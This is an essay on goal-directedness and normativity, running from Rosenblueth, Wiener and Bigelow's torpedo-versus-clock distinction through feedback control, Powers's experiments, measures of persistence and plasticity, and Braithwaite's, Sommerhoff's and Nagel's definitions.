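# Goal-Directedness and Persistence as the Mark of a Normative System

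## The clock and the target-seeking torpedo

A system is goal-directed if it reaches or stays in a particular state even when something pushes it away. A falcon chasing prey, a thermostat and a homing missile are all goal-directed. Philosophers and scientists have argued since the 1940s about what goal-directedness consists in. Some also think it explains how things in nature can go right or wrong, as when a biologist describes a heart as working badly.

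Much of the argument descends from *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943). Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow granted that people design clocks for a purpose, but denied that a clock's performance, though orderly, is itself purposeful, because there is "no specific final condition toward which the movement of the clock strives". They classed a torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism as "intrinsically purposeful". If something knocks the torpedo off course, it turns back towards the ship, whereas a clock set five minutes slow stays five minutes slow, because nothing in its mechanism responds to the gap between the hands and the right time.

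The paper came out of war work. The mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow were trying to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell arrived. In *Cybernetics*, Wiener (1948) recalls that this work led them to the role of feedback in voluntary movement, and so to the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth. The predictor was not a success, as Pickering notes in *The Birth of Cybernetics*. A shell could take twenty seconds to arrive, and according to Najafi and Galison (2003), in *The Ontology of the Enemy*, the device never predicted more than a couple of seconds ahead. But the paper became central to the founding of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines.

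### How the 1943 paper sorts behaviour

Rosenblueth and colleagues proposed to study an object through its output (the changes it produces in its surroundings) and its input (the outside events that modify it), leaving aside its inner structure. They defined behaviour as any change in an object with respect to its surroundings. This definition covers a thrown stone as well as a hunting cat, so they divided behaviour into successively narrower classes.

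They first classified behaviour by the source of its energy. In active behaviour, the object is the source of the energy in its output. In passive behaviour, the energy comes from elsewhere, as when someone throws a stone or a bird soars on moving air, controlling energy that stays outside it.

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" then divides active behaviour into purposeful and purposeless. Behaviour is purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to a goal, a final condition in which the object reaches "a definite correlation in time or in space" with some other object or event. A torpedo reaches such a condition when it strikes a ship. The paper admits that "may be interpreted" is vague and that the definition is largely meaningless as a working test. It keeps the concept because of voluntary action. Someone who decides to drink from a glass of water does not command particular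 muscles to contract in a particular order; the person selects the purpose, and the movements follow. The paper argues that purpose in such a case is a physiological fact and does not depend on anyone's interpretation. This is a reasonable ground for keeping the word, though it helps less with the torpedo, which has no voluntary acts.

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" uses the clock, the roulette wheel and the gun to argue that not all machines are purposeful. A roulette wheel is designed to favour no result. A gun may be used for a purpose, but hitting a target is not part of how it works, since it can be fired just as well at random. The philosopher Richard Taylor objected in 1950 that the paper's definition still counts almost anything as purposeful, even a clock that happens to break down at midnight on New Year's Eve. Rosenblueth and Wiener replied that he seemed to object to nearly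 everything in the paper.

The next division separates purposeful behaviour with feedback from purposeful behaviour without it. Engineers used "feedback" broadly for any return of a machine's output energy as input, including the kind that amplifies a signal. Rosenblueth and colleagues meant only negative feedback, in which the gap between the present state and the goal drives a change that reduces the gap. They called behaviour under such control teleological. The word had often implied a final cause, one that comes later than its effect, but they dropped that implication. A target-seeking torpedo responds to where the ship is now, so its course can be explained without a future cause.

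Their example of purposeful behaviour without feedback is a frog striking at a fly. The strike is so fast that nerve impulses would probably not have time to travel from the retina through the central nervous system to the muscles before it ends. If the fly moves after the strike has begun, the frog misses. They also include in this class a machine that cannot sense light but that someone has set to run into a lamp.

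Yet just before giving these examples, they wrote that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback, since some signals from the goal are necessary at some time. This is hard to reconcile with the examples. The frog's strike may still count as purposeful, because the frog sees the fly beforehand and that signal directs its aim, though not the stroke itself. The light-insensitive machine receives no signal from the lamp. Whoever set it supplied the direction, so it is unclear why it should count as purposeful when a gun, which someone also points, does not. It is therefore uncertain whether the torpedo differs from the clock because it arrives at a final condition or because it corrects its course on the way there. Most later definitions in this tradition require correction.

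Feedback behaviour divides further into predictive and non-predictive kinds. An amoeba moves towards the source to which it reacts, and there is no evidence that it extrapolates the path of a moving source. A cat chasing a mouse runs towards where the mouse is going to be, which is first-order prediction because the cat has only one path to anticipate. Throwing a stone at a moving target takes second-order prediction, of both the target's path and the stone's, and shooting with a bow takes a higher order still. Prediction also depends on the senses. On this account, a bloodhound following a trail does not predict, because smell gives information only about where things are and not about time. Behaviour does not have to be predictive to be purposeful in this scheme, so the amoeba's behaviour is as purposeful as the cat's.

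They admitted that their divisions rest on mixed criteria and that other schemes were available. They valued this one because it applies uniformly to machines and living things, whatever their complexity. They listed deep differences of structure and energy between the two, but claimed that the broad classes of behaviour are the same in both. This meant one could ask what a torpedo and a cat have in common without first deciding whether a torpedo has a mind.

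### A maker's purpose and a machine's target

The clock has a purpose only in the sense that its makers and owners want it to tell the time. Its wheels have no state to which they return. The navy likewise wants the torpedo to sink enemy ships, but the torpedo also steers towards whatever its mechanism detects.

The purpose a machine is built for usually matches the target its mechanism steers towards, because engineers build the mechanism to serve the purpose, but the two can differ. Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, discusses Rosenblueth and Wiener's 1950 example of a weapon that, against its designer's intentions, is organised in such a way that it kills innocent victims. Tugby also points out that a system that came about by accident could arguably still be goal-directed if its parts were organised in the right way. A designer's intention is therefore neither sufficient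 nor necessary for a machine to have a particular target.

Tugby presents both points as commitments of the system-property theory, the view that goal-directedness consists in a system's present organization and behaviour, not in its history or its designer's intentions. Its defenders also leave out the designer because they hope to explain goals in terms that do not already involve goals. An intention is itself directed at something, so explaining the torpedo's target by its designer's intention would leave that directedness unexplained.

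Biology has its own version of the distinction. Okasha (2022) observes in *Goal Attributions in Biology* that it makes sense to ask what a stag's antlers are for, but not what their goal is. Antlers are structures, and only an activity, a process or a behaving organism could have a goal.

Not all writers draw a line between the torpedo and the clock. Nicholson, a philosopher of biology, uses "intrinsic" in nearly the opposite way to Rosenblueth and colleagues in 1943. Nicholson calls every machine extrinsically purposive, because it works towards an end outside itself and serves the interests of its maker or user, and calls organisms intrinsically purposive. The torpedo then belongs with the clock. The disagreement is partly verbal, because Rosenblueth and colleagues were asking where the steering happens and Nicholson is asking whose interests the outcome serves. Writers also disagree about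 whether a clock is goal-directed. Okasha, reporting a criticism by the philosopher Ernest Nagel, mentions that the biologist Ernst Mayr wished to count the workings of a clock as goal-directed.

### Persistence and plasticity

The 1943 discussion of goals and final conditions is loose, so more exact terms help. A system's *target state* is the condition, or range of conditions, that it tends to reach or keep. For the torpedo, this is contact with the ship. For the human body's heat-regulation system, it is a temperature of about 37°C, which the system must keep maintaining. A *perturbation* is a change, inside or outside the system, that would keep it from the target state if nothing compensated. A strong cross-current and a fault that drags the rudder to one side are both perturbations for a torpedo, but a ripple too weak to affect where it ends up is not.

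*Persistence* is returning to a path towards the target state after a perturbation. Lee and McShea (2020), in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, describe a homing torpedo that follows the sound of passing whales off course, then turns back towards the ship when the whales have gone. Their other examples are a bacterium that keeps moving towards a piece of sugar although small currents in the dish repeatedly deflect it, and a student who stops to greet a friend and then walks on to the lecture hall. Persistence always has limits. No torpedo can recover from an empty fuel tank, for example, so the definition only requires the system to compensate for a certain range of perturbations.

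*Plasticity* is reaching the same target state from different starting points or by different routes. The torpedo reaches the ship whether a submarine launches it from the south or from the west, and the student gets to the lecture from either the dining hall or the dormitory. Tugby's falcon shows both properties. It flies towards its prey from wherever in a field it starts, and it adjusts its flight if the prey moves or an obstacle gets in the way.

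Persistence and plasticity tend to occur together, but Lee and McShea found that they seem to be partly independent. They devised a measure of each and applied both to bacteria swimming up a chemical gradient and to a person following a heat gradient. They measure persistence by how much more likely than chance an entity is to move towards its goal after a perturbation. For plasticity, they compare how much the entity's path lengthens when it starts farther from the goal with how much a straight path would lengthen. They argue that goal-directedness comes in degrees.

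A *goal-directed system* is one that shows persistence and plasticity towards a target state. Whether this definition is adequate is disputed, and Lee and McShea report that philosophers have reached no consensus on one. It does make the trouble with the frog easier to describe. A single strike shows no persistence, because nothing corrects it once it has begun, but a frog that misses and strikes again shows some. Whether the definition applies can therefore depend on how much of the frog's behaviour one considers.

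### Being correct and having a reason

A *norm* is a standard by which a state or performance counts as correct or incorrect. Bauer (2015), in *Normative Characterization in Biological and Cognitive Explanations*, explains the idea with the sentence "Fire exits are unblocked", said in a building where the exits are blocked. If the sentence is a report, the mismatch between words and world makes the sentence wrong, but if it is a rule, it expresses a norm, and the same mismatch means that the fault is in the world, with the blocked exits.

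A *normative system* is one whose own states or performances can be correct or incorrect by a norm that applies to it. The norm must apply to the system itself, because anyone can judge anything by any standard. A pebble too light to hold papers down is a poor paperweight, but few people would say the pebble had gone wrong.

Being subject to a standard is also different from having a reason to meet it. In *Rationality versus normativity*, Broome (2021) imagines a man brought up to wear a tie on weekdays, who ties it carefully each morning without ever having thought about the rule. Going without a tie on a Tuesday is incorrect according to the rule, but it does not follow that he ought to wear one or has any reason to. *Is rationality normative?* (Broome 2007) makes the same point with the Catholic rule against eating meat on Fridays. Eating meat on a Friday is incorrect according to Catholicism,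 but one can still ask whether there is a reason to abstain. Broome uses "normative" only for what involves reasons or an ought, which he considers the word's usual meaning in philosophy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normativity in Metaethics* draws a related contrast between kinds of reasons. Chess gives players a reason to castle early, but that reason may seem to have no genuine claim on anyone's attention, unlike the moral reason to be loyal to friends. Philosophers sometimes call reasons of the weightier kind "robustly" normative.

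For torpedoes and hearts, the sense of normativity at issue is the weaker one, correctness by a standard. Saying that a torpedo performs incorrectly when it misses does not imply that it ought to sink the ship, or that anyone has a reason to want the ship sunk. Consider the weapon that kills innocent victims. If its target state does set a standard for it, then each killing is correct by that standard, even though there is every reason to stop it.

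### Necessary or sufficient

Two questions recur throughout the debate about the torpedo's flexible target-reaching, meaning its persistence and plasticity towards a target state. Is this property *necessary* for a system to be normative, and is it *sufficient*? Swartz (1997) illustrates the difference with squares. Having four sides is necessary for being a square, because every square has four sides. It is not sufficient, because a trapezoid has four sides too. A sufficient condition guarantees the result, as being a square guarantees having four sides.

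The questions are independent, and the clock and the torpedo test them separately. Bauer holds that a natural counterpart of a norm needs a point of zero deviation and an arrangement that returns deviating states to it. If something like this is necessary, a slow clock breaks no norm of its own and is wrong only by the standard of the people who read it. Anyone who thinks the clock itself is malfunctioning would then have to find its standard outside its behaviour, perhaps in its design.

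A torpedo that passes under a ship's keel and runs on into open water is the hard case for the claim that flexible target-reaching is enough to give a system a standard of its own. If the claim is true, the torpedo has failed by its own standard, and so would any self-steering device that missed its target, however simple the device and whatever the target. If the claim is false, either some further fact about the torpedo makes the miss its own failure, or the miss is a failure only for the crew that fired it.

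## How feedback holds a system to its target

To turn back towards a ship, a torpedo must detect the ship's direction and move its rudder according to the difference between that direction and its own heading. A car's cruise control works in the same way and is easier to analyze. Gary Cziko uses it as the main example in *A Psychological Perspective on Purpose*, a chapter of *The Things We Do*.

The driver brings the car to 65 miles per hour and presses a button, and the cruise control stores that speed as its target. A sensor converts the rotation of the wheels into an electrical signal for the present speed. A comparator finds the difference between this signal and the target, called the *error*. The error drives an effector, the throttle, which sends more fuel to the engine if the car is too slow and less if it is too fast. The fuel changes the speed, the sensor registers the new speed,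 and the process repeats. This is negative feedback, because the response always works against the error.

A cruise control system can compensate for a hill, a headwind or a heavy trailer even though it can't detect any of them, because they all change the car's speed, which it can sense. The same mechanism can therefore compensate for disturbances that its designer never thought of.

"Error" here has its engineering sense of a difference between two quantities. A car travelling at 70 miles per hour when the stored value is 65 has an error of 5 miles per hour. Whether the car or its cruise control is therefore doing anything incorrectly is a separate question.

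### A worked example

Suppose a device steers along a straight line. Let *e*(*n*) be its distance from the line at step *n*, positive on one side and negative on the other. At each step the steering corrects a fraction *k* of the error, and a perturbation *d*(*n*) may push the device sideways:

*e*(*n*+1) = (1 − *k*) *e*(*n*) + *d*(*n*)

The table follows four devices that start 16 units off the line. Each receives one push of 10 units, between steps 2 and 3.

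| Strength of correction | Step 0 | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 (after the push) | Step 4 | Step 5 | Step 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *k* = 0.5 | 16 | 8 | 4 | 12 | 6 | 3 | 1.5 |
| *k* = 0 | 16 | 16 | 16 | 26 | 26 | 26 | 26 |
| *k* = 1.5 | 16 | −8 | 4 | 8 | −4 | 2 | −1 |
| *k* = 2.5 | 16 | −24 | 36 | −44 | 66 | −99 | 148.5 |

The first row shows persistence. The push raises the error from 4 to 12, and then the error halves at each step as it did before. The error also approaches zero from other starting points, which shows plasticity. A device with *k* = 0.5 that starts at 40 goes to 20, 10 and 5, and one that starts at −16, on the other side of the line, goes to −8 and −4.

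The second row behaves like the slow clock, which keeps whatever error it has. If someone moves the hands back another 10 minutes, the clock keeps that error too. A correctly set clock has an error of zero, but nothing keeps the error at zero. If the clock loses a minute a day, *d* is 1 every day and the error grows without limit.

A steady push affects a correcting device differently. With *k* = 0.5 and a push of 2 units at every step, the error settles at 4, because the correction is then half of 4, which cancels the push. In general the error settles at *d*/*k*. So this kind of feedback can keep a device near its target without bringing it exactly there. The equation is unrealistic in letting the device recover from a push of any size, since a real rudder can only turn so far.

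### When the correction is too strong

If nothing pushes the device, its error after *n* steps is its starting error multiplied by (1 − *k*)ⁿ. This shrinks towards zero only if *k* is between 0 and 2. When *k* is between 0 and 1, the device approaches the line from one side, and when *k* is 1, it arrives in a single step. Between 1 and 2, it crosses the line at every step but ends up closer. At 2, it swings between 16 and −16 forever, and above 2 the swings grow.

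The device with *k* = 2.5 measures its error accurately and always turns in the right direction, yet it gets farther from the line. Persistence therefore requires the response to error to be a suitable size as well as in the right direction. A device with *k* = −0.5 turns the wrong way. Its distances from the line are 16, 24, 36, the same as for *k* = 2.5, but it never crosses the line. Turning the wrong way is positive feedback, in which the response adds to the error.

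Rosenblueth and colleagues described such overshooting in 1943. They imagined a machine that steers towards a moving light. If it turns too far, the light on its other side delivers an even stronger stimulus, and the machine swings back and overshoots again. The swings grow and it misses the light. They compared this with patients who have damage to the cerebellum, which helps coordinate movement. At rest, such a patient shows no obvious disorder. But when the patient carries a glass of water from a table to the mouth, the glass swings more and more widely as it gets closer, until the water spills. From this resemblance, they suggested that the main function of the cerebellum is to control the feedback involved in purposeful movement. The resemblance makes the idea plausible but does not show that the machine and the patient overshoot by the same mechanism.

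The same limits on *k* appear in a more detailed model. In *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems*, the engineer William Powers (1978) simulated a person and an environment that act on each other in turn. At each step, the person's output moves a fraction of the way towards the value set by the current error. At one value of this fraction, the system reaches its steady state in a single step, as when *k* = 1. If the fraction is larger but less than twice that value, the system oscillates before settling. At twice that value it oscillates endlessly, as when *k* = 2.

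Powers needed the fraction because people respond strongly to small errors. In the experiments described below, a subject's response typically had an effect at least 30 times as large as the error that prompted it. At that ratio, a simulated subject that made its full response at every step would have a *k* of 31. To be stable, it has to change its output gradually, and it recovers fastest when each step takes the output about a thirty-first of the way to the full response.

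### Reaching a state and keeping it

The torpedo stops steering when it hits the ship, but a thermostat keeps working for as long as the house loses heat, turning the heating on when the room is too cold and off when it is warm enough. The body regulates its temperature in the same way. The 1943 definition of purpose, with its "final condition", fits the torpedo better than it fits the thermostat or the body.

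Powers's definition of control covers both. To control a variable is to bring it to a predetermined state and then actively maintain it there against any normal disturbance. The equation above also applies to both. A device with *k* = 0.5 that starts at 16 reaches the line, and one that is already on the line when the push of 10 comes moves back toward it, with errors of 10, 5 and 2.5. The torpedo differs from the thermostat in that something ends the torpedo's process when the error reaches zero.

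Devices that maintain a state are much older than the theory. *The Engineering of Purpose*, another of Cziko's chapters, opens with a 1624 description of a furnace by the inventor Cornelis Drebbel that would keep its fire at any desired heat.

Keeping a target state is harder to observe than reaching one, because a system that keeps its state well hardly seems to do anything. A room that stays at 20°C all evening may have a thermostat, or it may have thick walls and mild weather outside. Opening a window for ten minutes can show which, since only a thermostat would turn up the heating. *Measuring Human Behavior Through Controlled Perturbations* (2026) makes the general point that well-designed perturbations reveal features of a system that passive observation would miss.

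### What the system controls

Powers used perturbations of this kind to argue that control systems control what they sense rather than their outputs. In cruise control, for example, the sensed speed stays almost constant while the throttle moves with every hill and gust. As Cziko notes, one can therefore predict how long the car will take to cover a certain distance, but not how much fuel it will burn.

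In Powers's first experiment, a practised subject held a control stick and watched a short bar of light that could move up and down a screen. A computer added the position of the stick to a disturbance, a slowly changing random number, and the sum set the height of the bar. The subject could not see the disturbance, and the only task was to hold the bar level with a row of dots. The bar typically stayed close to its target, with an error within about 2% of full scale, and the movements of the stick were almost a mirror image of the disturbance.

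In these experiments, the strength of the correlation between the disturbance and the position of the stick was normally above 0.99. A controlled quantity, such as the height of the bar, normally had a correlation below 0.1 with either of them. Because the subject controlled the bar so well, a psychologist who looked for the stimulus behind the subject's movements would find almost no relation between those movements and the bar, even though the bar was the subject's only source of information about the disturbance.

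Another experiment tested whether an observer could discover what a person is controlling. The screen now showed four bars, each with its own random disturbance. The stick moved all four at once, two in one direction and two in the other. The subject chose one bar and held it steady. For each bar, Powers calculated how much it should vary if the stick and the disturbance were unrelated, and compared this with how much it did vary. The controlled bar varied far less than expected. When a strip of cardboard covered that bar, the subject could no longer control it, whereas covering the others made no difference. Subjects could also control less obvious things, such as the gap between two bars or the alignment of three. The stick constantly affected all of these quantities, so an observer could not tell from its effects alone which one the subject was holding steady.

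If Powers is right, a system's target state is a state of what it senses, which may differ from the state its users care about. A thermostat on a sunny wall keeps its sensor at 20°C and leaves the rest of the room cold. Powers points out that designers have to tie the sensed quantity closely to the effect the user wants and protect it from other influences. A torpedo that steers by sound keeps itself pointed at a sound, and it reaches the ship only if the sound comes from the ship. On this view, contact with the ship is the navy's target rather than the torpedo's.

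Powers makes a related point about tracking experiments in which the experimenter asks a subject to keep a pointer on a mark. The subject could instead hold the pointer steadily a little to one side, as a pilot does with the artificial horizon when deliberately losing altitude. The experimenter would then see an error where, by the subject's own target, there was none. The experimenter could correct it only by stopping and persuading the subject to adopt a different target. Error can therefore be measured against the experimenter's target or the subject's, a distinction that the word "error" tends to obscure.

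A person sets the target value of a thermostat or a cruise control from outside. Powers and Cziko hold that in living things the target comes from within. A passenger can ask a driver to slow down, for example, but the driver may refuse, or speed up to annoy the passenger. Powers supports the claim with an experiment in which subjects held the bar at "some other position" of their own choosing. This shows that the apparatus did not fix the target, but it doesn't rule out outside influence, since the subjects picked a new position because the experimenter had asked them to.

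Powers's disagreement with engineers is partly about words. Engineers call the car's speed an output because the engine produces it, and Powers calls it an input because the sensor registers it, but both describe the same loop. The disagreement becomes substantive when the sensed quantity and the wider effect differ, as they do on the sunny wall. Powers also hoped that control of input would become the basis of a scientific revolution in psychology and biology. Experiments in which people hold a bar of light steady are weak support for such a general claim, because the task requires them to control it. However, Powers presented the experiments as demonstrations of principle and warned against assuming that every example of behaviour involves control.

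### Measuring persistence and plasticity

Powers's test establishes whether a system controls a given quantity. Lee and McShea wanted to know how persistent and how plastic a system is. They define persistence as

*P* = (*G*/*N* − *R*) / (1 − *R*)

where *N* is the number of moves an entity makes in some region, *G* is the number that bring it closer to the goal, and *R* is the probability that a randomly moving entity would make such a move there. A value of 1 means that every move is towards the goal, and 0 means that the entity does no better than chance. On an open line *R* is 0.5. Near a wall it may be higher or lower, because the wall rules out some moves.

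To measure plasticity, they plot path length against starting distance for many runs and fit a line with slope *S*. Plasticity is *Q* = 1/*S*, so an entity that always takes the direct route has a slope of 1 and a plasticity of 1.

In the steering example, these measures separate devices that otherwise look equally successful. Without pushes, the device with *k* = 0.5 scores 1 on both persistence and plasticity. The device with *k* = 1.5 also ends every step closer to the line, so its persistence is 1, but it zigzags along a path of 48 from a start at 16, so its plasticity is only a third. A device with *k* = 0 that receives random pushes in both directions wanders, and its persistence is about 0.

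The first real entities that Lee and McShea measured were *E. coli* bacteria in a narrow channel where a chemical attractant was more concentrated at one end. These bacteria swim straight for a while, then tumble and set off in a random direction, and their straight runs last longer when the concentration is rising. Lee and McShea used the bacteria's positions, recorded every half second. In most parts of the channel persistence was only about 0.04, which means about 52% of moves were towards the attractant. Plasticity was 0.714 for one goal line and 0.502 for another nearer the concentrated end.

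A person then searched for a heat source hidden under a metal plate by moving one finger along the lines of a grid. Over 40 runs, the person's persistence ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 at distances of up to about 12 grid units from the source, while plasticity was 0.176. Between one and two units away, for instance, 89 of 136 moves (65%) were towards the source, against 38% expected by chance, which gives a persistence of 0.44.

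The person was more persistent than the bacteria and less plastic, but Lee and McShea draw little from this because the two tasks were so different. On average, the person could feel the heat only from about four units away, roughly ten centimetres, and had to search for it until then. Persistence was above zero even during the search, because the person tended to avoid the edges of the plate and explore new ground. Part of the score therefore came from sensible searching, without any signal from the goal. The plasticity figures for the bacteria favour short paths because they include only bacteria that reached the goal line while the camera was following them, though Lee and McShea think that their use of medians limits this bias.

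A more basic limitation is that nobody perturbed the systems being measured. Lee and McShea treat a tendency to move towards the goal from any point as equivalent to recovery from a perturbation. This is reasonable for bacteria, whose own tumbles keep throwing them off course, but a marble rolling to the bottom of a bowl would also score well. The investigator must also know in advance where the goal is, and the measures do not work for avoidance, as when a rabbit runs from a fox. Lee and McShea set no score above which a system counts as goal-directed.

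### Later measurements

Chis-Ciure and Levin (2025), in *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0*, also use random movement as a baseline, but they compare the resources used, such as time. They propose measuring intelligence as the base-10 logarithm of the ratio between the resources a random search would use and those the organism uses. An amoeba takes about 100 seconds to move ten of its own lengths towards a chemical source. They estimate that random movement would take 15,000 to 20,000 seconds, which gives a score between 2.18 and 2.30. A different standard formula for random movement lowers the score to between 1.88 and 2.00.

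Their second case depends much more on the baseline. Barium chloride destroys the heads of certain flatworms, which then take about 37 days to grow new heads that tolerate it. About 2,700 gene transcripts change their activity during the regrowth. Chis-Ciure and Levin suppose that a random search would have to try combinations of ten of these, and they calculate a score of about 21, or about a 10²¹-fold advantage over random search, which they consider conservative. But the score mostly reflects the number of possible combinations, so a different assumption about what a random search would have to cover would change it enormously. The measure also doesn't require the system to correct its errors, so a well-aimed bullet would beat a random search by a wide margin too.

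Cool, Hartl and colleagues (2026), in *Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent*, perturbed four patterns in Lenia, a computer simulation in which every cell of a grid updates its value by the same local rule. Each pattern travels across the grid while keeping its shape. In separate runs, they blocked the information from a small patch at each point of a pattern's body. They recorded whether the pattern regained its normal form, how long that took, how distorted it became on the way, and how far its direction of travel changed. The results varied widely, from a pattern that died from blockages at most points along its front to one that survived every blockage of this size.

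Patterns that recovered their form often travelled in a new direction afterwards, and large turns occurred only after slow and heavily distorted recoveries. The patterns were persistent in form but not in heading, so whether a system returns after a perturbation depends on which variable is considered, much as it did with Powers's four bars. Lenia also has no separate sensor, comparator or stored target value. Its patterns recover through the same rule that moves them, so a system can be persistent without having the separate parts found in a cruise control.

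*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test in which a language model has to build a tower of 15 blocks. The tower collapses when it reaches a certain height, and the model can give up or start again. Starting again counts as a sign of goal-directedness. A second test counts how many times a model repeats a measurement to improve an estimate. However, language models can get stuck repeating the same output, which looks like persistence but may have nothing to do with how far the model is from its goal. To tell the two apart, one would have to check whether the model stops once further attempts are pointless.

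All these measures require the investigator to choose a goal, a variable or a random baseline. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) concludes that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively, and that such measurements indicate only how well a formal model fits a system. This is a fair criticism of any single number meant to express how goal-directed something is, as the flatworm's score shows. It applies less to the narrower finding that a particular variable returns to a particular value after a particular push. Powers chose which bars to test, but his choice did not determine which one the subject was holding steady, or that control would fail when the cardboard covered it.

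## The names different authors give the property

Rosenblueth and colleagues called behaviour that reaches a target flexibly "purposeful", and Powers called it control. Other authors have described it, or something close to it, as directive activity, plasticity, directive correlation, directive organization, teleonomy and robustness. Some of these labels differ only in wording, but others add a condition, such as having an evolved program or a mental representation of the goal, so the same frog or thermostat can meet one author's definition and fail another's.

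### Alternative means to one end

The British biologist E. S. Russell wrote in 1945 about the "directive activity" of living things. In the description Tugby quotes, the activity persists towards its goal, and the organism uses alternative means to the same end and achieves results "in the face of difficulties". The use of alternative means is plasticity, and the other two features are persistence.

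Russell also believed that we could never understand the organism through physics and chemistry alone, according to the Nature Institute's *Can Biologists Speak of the "Whole Organism"?* One can accept Russell's description of the behaviour without accepting this claim about how to explain it. Kodaj (2023) separates description from explanation in *The Metaphysics of Spooky Teleology*, which first defines a thing as having the goal of reaching a state *G* if it has a plastic and persistent disposition to reach *G*. A rat in a maze with food at the centre has such a disposition if it gets to the food from any entrance and finds another way when someone blocks a passage.

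Kodaj then defines "spooky" teleology, the kind modern science supposedly abolished, by adding the condition that the disposition does not reduce to the properties of the thing's parts or of other things. Russell's view is close to this second definition, while system-property theorists need only the first.

The philosopher R. B. Braithwaite defined plasticity in purely causal terms. Let *e* be the state in which a system starts, *f* a complete set of the outside conditions that affect it from then on, and Γ a type of outcome. Together, *e* and *f* determine a chain of causes and effects, which may or may not end in Γ. Braithwaite's *variancy*, φ, is the set of all the outside conditions under which it does:

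φ = {*f* : the chain that *e* and *f* determine ends in Γ}

The behaviour is plastic if φ has more than one member. Suppose the rat starts at the east entrance. In *f*₁ every passage is open, in *f*₂ a door closes the shortest passage, and in *f*₃ a hurdle stands in that passage. If the rat reaches the food in all three cases, φ contains all three. A rat that turns back at hurdles has only *f*₁ and *f*₂ in its variancy, so it is less plastic.

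The door may close while the rat is already running, so Braithwaite's plasticity includes much of what the philosopher Ernest Nagel later called persistence. Tugby notes in *Teleology* that for writers like Braithwaite, different "initial positions" meant different environmental conditions, not just different starting places. But the definition doesn't require the system to detect and correct errors. A frog that strikes accurately at flies in many different places has a large variancy, even if it can't adjust a strike in progress.

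Braithwaite wanted the definition to explain why it is useful to talk about goals. Let ψ be the set of conditions that are likely to arise. If every member of ψ is also in φ, we can predict that the system will reach Γ even if we don't know which conditions it will meet. Someone who has watched the rat cope with every sort of obstacle in the maze can predict that it will find the food, and does not need to know its route or how its brain works.

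The philosopher Andrew Woodfield objected that any process becomes plastic if one describes its beginning finely enough. Kodaj illustrates this with a defective rat that reaches the food from a single starting state. If one molecule in that state is changed, the rat still reaches the food, so it succeeds from two starting states, and many more are easy to find. A clock would also count as plastic, since it shows noon at noon whether or not a speck of dust has settled on its case. Kodaj replies that one should describe the start, the path and the end at the same level of detail. This seems right. At the level of detail needed to say that a clock shows the right time, the speck of dust makes no difference, but moving the hands does, and the clock does not correct that change.

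### Directive correlation

In 1950 Gerd Sommerhoff proposed a definition that compares what a system does with the circumstances in which it does it. Let *R* be a response, *E* the circumstances at the same moment, and *G* a later outcome. *R* and *E* are *directively correlated* with respect to *G* if there is some earlier variable, *C*, that meets two conditions:

1. Within some range, a change in *C* would have changed both *R* and *E*.
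2. Each pair of *R* and *E* that a value of *C* produces leads to *G*, whereas a response from one pair combined with the circumstances from another does not.

Sommerhoff called *C* the coenetic variable, from the Greek word for "common", because it is a common cause of the response and the circumstances.

A chicken pecking at grain illustrates this correlation. *C* is the position of a grain just before the peck, *E* is its position when the beak comes down, *R* is where the chicken aims, and *G* is getting the grain. The chicken gets the grain by aiming three centimetres to the left when the grain is there, or two centimetres to the right when the grain is there. It would miss if it aimed two centimetres to the right when the grain was three centimetres to the left. A single peck cannot show that the correlation exists, because a mechanical chicken that always pecked the same spot could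 also succeed if a grain happened to be there. Unlike the real chicken, it would not have changed its aim if the grain had been somewhere else.

Feedback is one way to produce directive correlation. On a cold evening, the low temperature outside increases both the heat that a house loses and, through the thermostat, the heat that the boiler supplies. The definition also covers a response that the system fits to its circumstances in advance, so the frog's strike qualifies. The clock does not qualify, even though its hands move in step with the sun, because no common variable adjusts both. If the Earth turned a little more slowly one morning, the hands would still move at their usual rate.

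The idea also interested W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and early cybernetician. *Directive correlation (Sommerhoff)*, a page in the index to his journal on ashby.info, lists attempts from 1958 and 1959 to restate the idea in set theory.

### Nagel's directively organized system

Nagel's 1961 definition concerns how the parts of a system compensate for one another. Tugby sets it out in Nagel's symbols, where *S* is the system, *E* is its environment, and *G* is a state that *S* is in or could be in. *S* has parts *A*, *B*, *C* and so on, whose conditions affect whether *S* is in *G*. A subscript gives the condition of each part, so (*A*ₓ*B*ᵧ*C*_z) describes the whole system at a given time.

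Suppose *S* is in *G*, and one part then changes in a way that would take *S* out of *G* if the other parts stayed as they were. Nagel called this a *primary variation*. *S* is *directively organized* if, when such a variation occurs, the parts change so that at some later time *S* is still in *G* or is tending towards it. Nagel added a variable for the environment, *F*_w, to include disturbances from outside.

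One of Nagel's examples is the system that keeps mammals' blood at about 90% water. According to Bedau's *Goal-directed systems and the good*, the kidneys remove water from the blood and the muscles release water into it. Each responds to the concentration of water in the blood, and neither responds directly to the other.

Some invented figures show how the definition applies. Let *A* be the kidneys, *B* the muscles and *F* the intake from drinking, with subscripts giving units of water per hour. At first the kidneys remove 6 units, the muscles release 2 and drinking supplies 4, so the state is (*A*₆*B*₂) with *F*₄. The amount of water in the blood is steady because 4 + 2 − 6 = 0.

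Suppose the kidneys slow to 5 units an hour. If nothing else changed, the blood would gain 1 unit an hour and eventually leave *G*, so this is a primary variation. As the concentration rises, the muscles release less. When their release falls to 1 unit an hour, the state is (*A*₅*B*₁) and the total is again zero.

A large drink is a change in the environment. Starting again from (*A*₆*B*₂), suppose intake rises from 4 to 9. The muscles cut their release to 1, and the kidneys speed up to 10, which stops the concentration from rising further. To remove the water that has already built up, the kidneys must work faster for a while, perhaps at 12 units an hour. The blood then loses 2 units an hour until it is back at about 90%, when the kidneys can settle at 10.

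Neither organ keeps a constant rate. What stays nearly constant is the concentration, as the speed of a car does under cruise control while its throttle moves. Nagel's definition does not specify what mechanism links the parts, so it doesn't require a separate sensor or a stored target value. It does require changes that compensate for a disturbance, which Braithwaite and Sommerhoff do not. (Nagel added a further condition to exclude pendulums.)

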